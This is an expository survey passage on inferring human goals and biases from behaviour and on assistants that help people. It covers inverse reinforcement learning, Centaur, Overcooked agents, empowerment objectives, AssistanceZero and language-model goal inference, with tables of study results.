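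In the test world, an agent walks through a small town to find lunch. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee that it will change its mind. It sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A *sophisticated* agent expects to be tempted, so it takes a longer route. The observer uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer the agent's wants, beliefs, discounting, foresight and random noise.

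In one case, the agent ate doughnuts on two trips and reached the café on the third by the longer route. Although the agent ate doughnuts more often, the model assigned a probability of 0.59 to it preferring the café, because avoiding temptation explains the detour. Of the 50 people who saw the same trips, 27 agreed. That margin is too small to establish a majority view, but it suggests that many people don't simply count choices.

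When people didn't know what the agent believed, many explained the detour by suggesting that it had been heading for a noodle shop without realising the shop was closed. The model could produce this explanation too. A single path may be evidence of temptation, a false belief or an ordinary preference, so the observer has to consider all three until it sees something that distinguishes them.

A known bias can even make it easier to infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone with a reward on either side and a hole nearby. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward was larger, so their behaviour wouldn't show which one they wanted more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows their preference, but only to an observer who knows they are an optimist.

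The list of mistakes is also never complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added planners that don't look far enough ahead, but people go wrong in many other ways. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and finishes late. An observer that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

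Even a small error in the model can matter a great deal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mild mistake about how people choose can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose the woman follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, except that once in a thousand mornings her hand slips to the wrong jar. She values tea 9 points above coffee and 20 points above washing powder. An observer who doesn't know about the slips calculates the differences from the log-odds of her choices:

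| Choice | True difference | How often she takes the wrong jar | Inferred difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tea or coffee | 9 | 0.11% | 6.8 |
| Tea or washing powder | 20 | 0.10% | 6.9 |

The observer's model is right on 999 mornings out of 1,000, yet it implies that she minds washing powder hardly more than coffee.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues trained a network to act as the planner, to try to avoid having to list biases. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Once it imitates a demonstrator's way of planning, the researchers hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the policy matches what the demonstrator did.

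Mindermann and Armstrong's result would apply to an unrestricted planner, so the researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. They also either supplied the true reward for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations or started the network off as an optimal planner.

The demonstrators were simulated agents in mazes, with six ways of planning, including short-sightedness, overconfidence and both kinds of hyperbolic discounting. Each had a version with Boltzmann noise and one without. The table averages the results. "Reward recovered" is the true reward that an ideal agent collects by maximising the *inferred* reward, as a share of the greatest possible true reward. The last column shows how often each method predicted the demonstrator's action after the walls moved.

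| Planner | Reward recovered, no noise | Reward recovered, noise | Actions predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 59% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 59% |
| Network that learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 60% |
| Network that started as optimal, then learned | 87% | 86% | 61% |
| Network that learned with no such help | 3% | 3% | 69% |
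| Exact calculation of near-optimal plans | 96% | 48% | 24% |

The method that predicted actions best recovered almost none of the reward. Its score was the same for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests the rewards it inferred had little to do with any of them. The exact calculation predicted actions worst but recovered the most reward from demonstrators without noise. Prediction scores are hard to compare here because several actions are often equally good, but these results are still direct evidence that a more accurate predictor can be much worse at inferring what someone wants.

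Shah and colleagues conclude that using a network as the planner hurt more than learning the biases helped. That is true for the demonstrators without noise, but with noise, the learned planners did far better than the exact one, which was built on the wrong assumption about noise. An exact planner with the right assumption might have done better than all of them, but the study doesn't include one. The experiments also used no real people, for whom nobody could supply thousands of true rewards.

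Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, don't model the causes of mistakes at all. They ask only for a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how much reward each demonstrator $k$ loses through mistakes, and keep every reward function that respects all of the limits:

$$\max_{\pi'} V_r(\pi') - V_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

Suppose that the woman fetches tea on 97 mornings out of 100 and coffee, by mistake, on the other 3. The right drink is worth 1 each morning, and the observer rejects any explanation that implies an average loss of more than 0.03 per morning. "She always wants coffee" implies an average loss of 0.97, so the observer rejects it. The observer keeps "she always wants tea", which implies a loss of 0.03, but also keeps "she wanted coffee on those 3 mornings and tea on the rest", which implies no mistakes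 at all.

Other people can help rule this out. Suppose two flatmates share her taste and the same limit, but each slips on 3 different mornings. If coffee had been right on the woman's 3 mornings, each flatmate would have been wrong on those as well as on their own, and would have lost 0.06, which is over the limit. Among rewards that favour one drink each morning, only "always tea" fits all three people. Kim and colleagues prove that such a method can recover suitable rewards even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided their behaviour is varied enough.

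The method works only if the limits are high enough. If the woman slips on 10 mornings and the observer allows for only 3, the observer discards the true reward. The observer can't infer the right limit from behaviour, so choosing one is another normative assumption, though a fairly modest one. Shared mistakes are harder to handle. If all three flatmates go to the old cupboard after every unseen swap, a reward for coffee on those mornings fits what all of them do. A reward that is equal for all actions also passes every test, so the researchers need further rules to exclude rewards that don't distinguish between behaviours.

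### A predictor trained on ten million choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a direct predictor of human behavior that covers many known biases. Centaur is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained on written records of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. As in behavioral cloning, it learned to give high probability to what each person did next.

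Centaur's average log loss was 0.44 on people left out of the training data, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 0.64 to the choice a person made, while the specialised models assigned about 0.57. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had a specialised model. It also did better when they changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a gambling task.

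Critics doubt that Centaur does this by understanding the tasks. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of its advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models when the researchers removed the task, but it did worse than those models on some tasks when the researchers removed the earlier choices. This resembles how the driving clone learned to repeat the last action.

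*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four when it was given only the keys a person had pressed. It beat them on all four when only the instructions were removed, and also when it was given a false instruction to always answer "J".

The false instruction is a weaker test than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what people do, and the person in the record didn't always press J, so ignoring the instruction was reasonable. Centaur could also have worked out the task from the record of what the person saw and won. The result with only the keys is better evidence of a shortcut. But Centaur did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so it must use more than the sequence of keys.

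Musslick (2025) points out that a model can predict each response from the previous ones and still fail to produce plausible behaviour on its own. Binz and colleagues had already run this harder test on three tasks, feeding Centaur its own choices instead of a person's, and its results resembled people's. In one task, players choose a spaceship, land on a planet and look for treasure. Some people plan, working out which ship usually reaches the better planet, while others tend to choose whichever ship last led to treasure. Centaur produced both kinds of behaviour, and mixtures of them, in roughly human proportions.

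Nothing in those simulated choices marks one strategy as a mistake. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that the task has no objectively correct answers, so to measure errors the paper has to define planning as optimal and count any departure from it as suboptimal. Centaur's training doesn't make this distinction, because the log loss treats a bias and a considered choice the same way. Removing Centaur's shortcuts would help it predict both better, but it still wouldn't distinguish them.

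A good predictor could still help someone find mistakes. They could ask it what the woman would do if she knew about the swap, and compare that with what she does without knowing. The difference is the effect of her ignorance, though a person has to supply the rule that her informed choice is the one that counts. The rule won't catch every mistake. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. He already knows what smoking does, so even a predictor told that he is well informed will correctly predict that he will smoke.

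## Helping people with and without inferring their goals

An assistant can often help someone without working out everything they want. Suppose a robot shares the woman's kitchen. It could infer that she wants tea and act on that goal by bringing her the jar. If its own goal is to wash up, it could use a predictor of her actions to plan how to stay out of her way. Or it could help without modelling her goals at all, by opening both cupboards and clearing the floor.

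### Merging in front of another driver

In an early comparison, *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) put a robot car in the middle lane of a simulated road, with trucks blocking the middle and right lanes ahead and a simulated human driver approaching from behind. The robot did best by merging left in front of the human, who would slow down to make room. If the robot didn't foresee that the human would slow down, it waited for the human to pass and lost time.

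Two of the methods chose the robot's plan $u_R$ in the same way:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R\big(u_R,\ \hat u_H(u_R)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the robot's own reward, and $\hat u_H(u_R)$ is the human's predicted response to the plan. The reward-based method assumed that the human also maximised a reward, made up of features such as making progress and keeping clear of other cars. It learned the features' weights by IRL and computed the human's best response. The direct predictor was a network that output the response without using a reward for the human. A model-free method learned how the robot should drive by trial and error, without predicting the human's behaviour.

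| Method | Data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-based | A human driving alone | Merged in front from the start, though imperfectly |
| Reward-based | A human near a robot at constant speed | Merged better |
| Direct predictor | A human near a robot at constant speed | Didn't learn to merge in front |
| Direct predictor | The robot's own drives | Didn't learn to merge in front |
| Direct predictor | The robot's own drives and ideal merges | Reached a similar reward with about ten times the data |
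| Model-free | Several orders of magnitude more driving | Never came close |

Both the reward-based method and the direct predictor began with recordings of a human driving alone. The planner could use the reward for keeping clear of other cars to predict that the human would brake if the robot cut in. The direct predictor had no examples of a robot affecting a human, so its predictions hardly depended on the robot's plan. Letting the robot collect its own data didn't help, because it never tried to merge in front of the human and so collected no examples of the human giving way.

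The reward-based method had a large advantage because the simulated human used exactly the features and planning that the method assumed. Swamy and colleagues then changed the human in eight ways, for example by adding blind spots or making the driver panic. The reward-based method still started ahead. With enough data, the direct predictor caught up in most cases but didn't surpass it.

This robustness was partly luck. One changed driver wanted to stay in front of the robot, and the reward-based method wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down a lot. The error led the planner, which planned only a short way ahead, to favor merging, and merging turned out to be better over the whole drive. Swamy and colleagues expect direct predictors to outperform reward-based ones in most settings, given enough of the right data. Such data is now much easier to get, and the Waymo models described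 earlier must have learned from many merges.

### Practising with a cloned teammate

Unlike the robot car, which pursued its own goal, the two cooks in the video game Overcooked share one. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for points. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a clone on half of the games, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to score as many points as possible with the clone as its partner.

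Sixty people then each played with one of three agents. In three kitchens, the agent that had practised with the clone scored higher than the agents that had practised only with themselves or with other artificial agents. In the other two kitchens, where the clone was a poor model of people, it did about as well as the better of the other two agents. Agents trained without human data had learned rigid routines. One used only the top pot, and stood waiting for its partner to serve soup from that pot while the partner filled the bottom one.

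In simulation, the clone was a worse teammate than the agent that had practised with it, so a rough model of a person can be more useful for planning than for copying. But planning with such a model can also fail. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that assumed its partner would act exactly like one clone, and the planner got stuck in loops when they paired it with a second clone trained on the other half of the same games.

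The agent never had to infer what its partner wanted, because the game's points defined the goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how ignoring a partner's preferences can make an agent's help fail. In its example, a player who prefers tomatoes collects only those, but an agent trained without human data adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. The proposed remedy is to train the agent with partners who have many different preferences.

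Other successors to the single clone also aim for variety or adaptation. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on partners with different ways of coordinating. In one kitchen in a study with 25 people, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score that players got with an expert human partner. *CooT* (2025) uses transformers that learn to coordinate with a partner from their interaction so far. Carroll's clones are still useful as stand-ins for people, and *BCR-DRL* (2024) tested its agents with them.

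### Giving a person more influence

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant could help by increasing a person's ability to affect their surroundings, with no information about their goal. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed this idea into a method that works in larger environments. Their assistant maximises the person's *effective empowerment*:

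$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I\big(a_t^H;\ s^+ \mid s_t\big)\right]$$

Here $a_t^H$ is the person's action, and $s^+$ is a later situation. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the action reveals about $s^+$. Suppose the woman goes left or right equally often, and left leads to tea while right leads to coffee. Her action then determines her drink, so $I$ is 1 bit. If a box blocks the right shelf and she ends up with tea either way, $I$ is 0. A robot that moves the box raises her empowerment from 0 to 1 bit without knowing which drink she prefers.

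To estimate this quantity, Myers and colleagues train networks to distinguish what followed a given moment from what followed other moments. The assistant's reward is the difference between an estimate that uses the person's action and one that leaves it out. The system therefore learns to predict the effects of a person's actions, but it does not rank those effects by how much the person wants them.

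The method did well in Overcooked, where the table gives the average score with each assistant:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | AvE | Random actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Another clone played the "person" in these games, and the study included no real people. The assistant that inferred a reward did little or no better than one acting at random, so an assistant that beats it might not beat one that infers goals well.

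Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and reward. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, can reach every situation and plans far enough ahead, then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $J$ is the person's average reward and $e$ is about 2.718. More empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for $J$. But $J$ is an average over many possible reward functions, and the proof assumes that these are spread evenly over all situations, a condition that *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) repeats. Real wants aren't spread evenly. Hardly anyone wants the tea on the floor, but the proof gives that outcome the same weight as tea in a cup.

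A person may also not want more influence. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. This limits where they can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having the child.

A further problem in the kitchen example is that effective empowerment depends on what the woman actually does. If she chooses tea on 97 mornings out of 100, an observer can usually guess her choice, so $I$ is only 0.19 bits. A robot would raise it to 1 bit by hiding the tea and leaving her equally likely to choose coffee or cocoa.

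Other people can lose out too. A robot might clear the woman's path by pushing the box in front of her flatmate. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how much less influence a bystander has than they would with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Counting any loss, however small, assistants that helped one user reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 percent of randomly generated grid worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layout, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm.

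### Writing the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) adapts empowerment to programming assistants. When a programmer's next few lines are easy to predict, writing them gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out. The method therefore finds the longest stretch of code that is likely enough according to a language model, and trains the assistant to write that stretch and then stop. A similar assistant in the kitchen would fill the kettle but leave the woman to choose a jar.

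Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit. Fourteen preferred the trained one. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions and 6.2 percent of the untrained one's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, and these were about half as long, so people may have preferred it just because it interrupted them less. All the tasks were competitive programming problems.

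In practice, this assistant is a direct predictor with a rule for when to stop. It doesn't need to infer what the program is for, but like a behavioral clone, it can't distinguish correct steps from mistakes when both are predictable.

### Predicting the goal and the person together

An *assistance game* treats helping as a game in which the person and the assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up such a game in Minecraft, where players build with blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, too many to list.

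AssistanceZero avoids listing them by predicting the house one position at a time. From everything that has happened so far, a network estimates the probability of each type of block at each position. It also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how well things will go from here. A planner uses these outputs to simulate possible futures. Since it doesn't know the true goal $\theta$, it averages the reward over the network's estimate:

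$$\hat R = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat p(\theta \mid \text{history})$$

A correct block scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.8 at some position, placing stone there scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. At a probability of 0.4 the average is −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere. The goal is explicit here because engineers can read the predicted house, although nobody wrote a list of houses for the network to choose from at run time. Training requires the true houses, which the simulator supplies.

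The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared several. The table shows each one's log loss in predicting real people's actions (lower is better) and how much of a house it completed alone in ten minutes.

| Simulated person | Log loss | House finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward maximiser that plans ahead | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| Clone combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
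| Real people | – | 80% |

The clone predicted single actions best but built far too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. Adding a planner made the predictions slightly worse but the building much more realistic. These combined models seemed to produce the best assistants, so they are a stronger replacement for the plain clones used in Overcooked. They also rely on an assumption about how people act on a goal, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

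Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict the builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, and acted when it was confident. The other started from that predictor and learned to copy an expert human assistant. Real people gave the ratings, which are out of 5, and the other figures come from a simulated builder.

| Assistant | Share of house it built | Builder's actions | Rating |
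| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 2.3% | 240 | – |
| Copies an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero used corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Predicting the builder's actions gives no reason to do this, since the builder might have removed them one by one.

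The expert examples for imitation came from only about nine sessions, though, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation. Practice alone wasn't enough. A standard model-free method and an earlier version of AssistanceZero practised with the same simulated builder, but the model-free method built at most 7 percent of the house, compared with 27 percent for AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues think the model-free method failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and act on it at the same time, from a very noisy reward.

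After training, AssistanceZero did just as well without simulating futures. Its network had learned to choose good actions directly, much as an amortised network learns to reproduce a planner's outputs. A system can therefore need a planner and an explicit goal to learn how to help, but can then act without running the planner.

### Hidden goals and language models

Language models can now supply the predictions that an inverse planner needs. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a robot and a person built a structure from coloured pieces. Each knew only how it should look from their own side. A language model predicted what the person would do under each of four possible goals, then compared these predictions with what the person had done. The robot used the resulting goal probabilities to plan,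 and ordinary software checked that each move was physically possible.

Five people tried the robot with goal inference, without it, and with a policy trained by reinforcement learning:

| Robot | Average steps | People who finished | Trust afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without it | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

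Four people gave up on the reinforcement-learning robot in frustration, but in simulation, two reinforcement-learning policies together finished every structure in five steps. They had learned to work with each other, like the Overcooked agents that trained without people. Goal inference itself saved about one step in a study of five graduate students, so its benefit is much less certain. People could also talk to the robot, which may have made inference less necessary.

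Even if a model judges someone's beliefs correctly, it may not act on that judgement. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested this with two agents and two boxes, one of which held a reward. One agent knew which box held it and had to guide or mislead the other through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Most of the 11 vision-language models couldn't send consistent signals. One model moved and looked towards the right box when cooperating, but its partner's choices were almost unrelated to those signals.

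A system called PCM-LLM, which has a separate module for reasoning about other minds, succeeded in every condition. When Yan and colleagues trained two of the vision-language models to copy its actions, both got worse at cooperating. The researchers suggest rewarding the final outcome instead of each copied action, because good communication depends on the whole exchange.

PCM-LLM's success shows that the task is possible, but its designers built much of the necessary structure into it by hand. The study had no separate score for the models' judgements about their partners, so some failures may have come from poor vision or movement. Removing the images improved one model's signals. All the vision-language models had 15 billion parameters or fewer, and more capable ones may do better, as GPT-6 Astra did in the Director Task.
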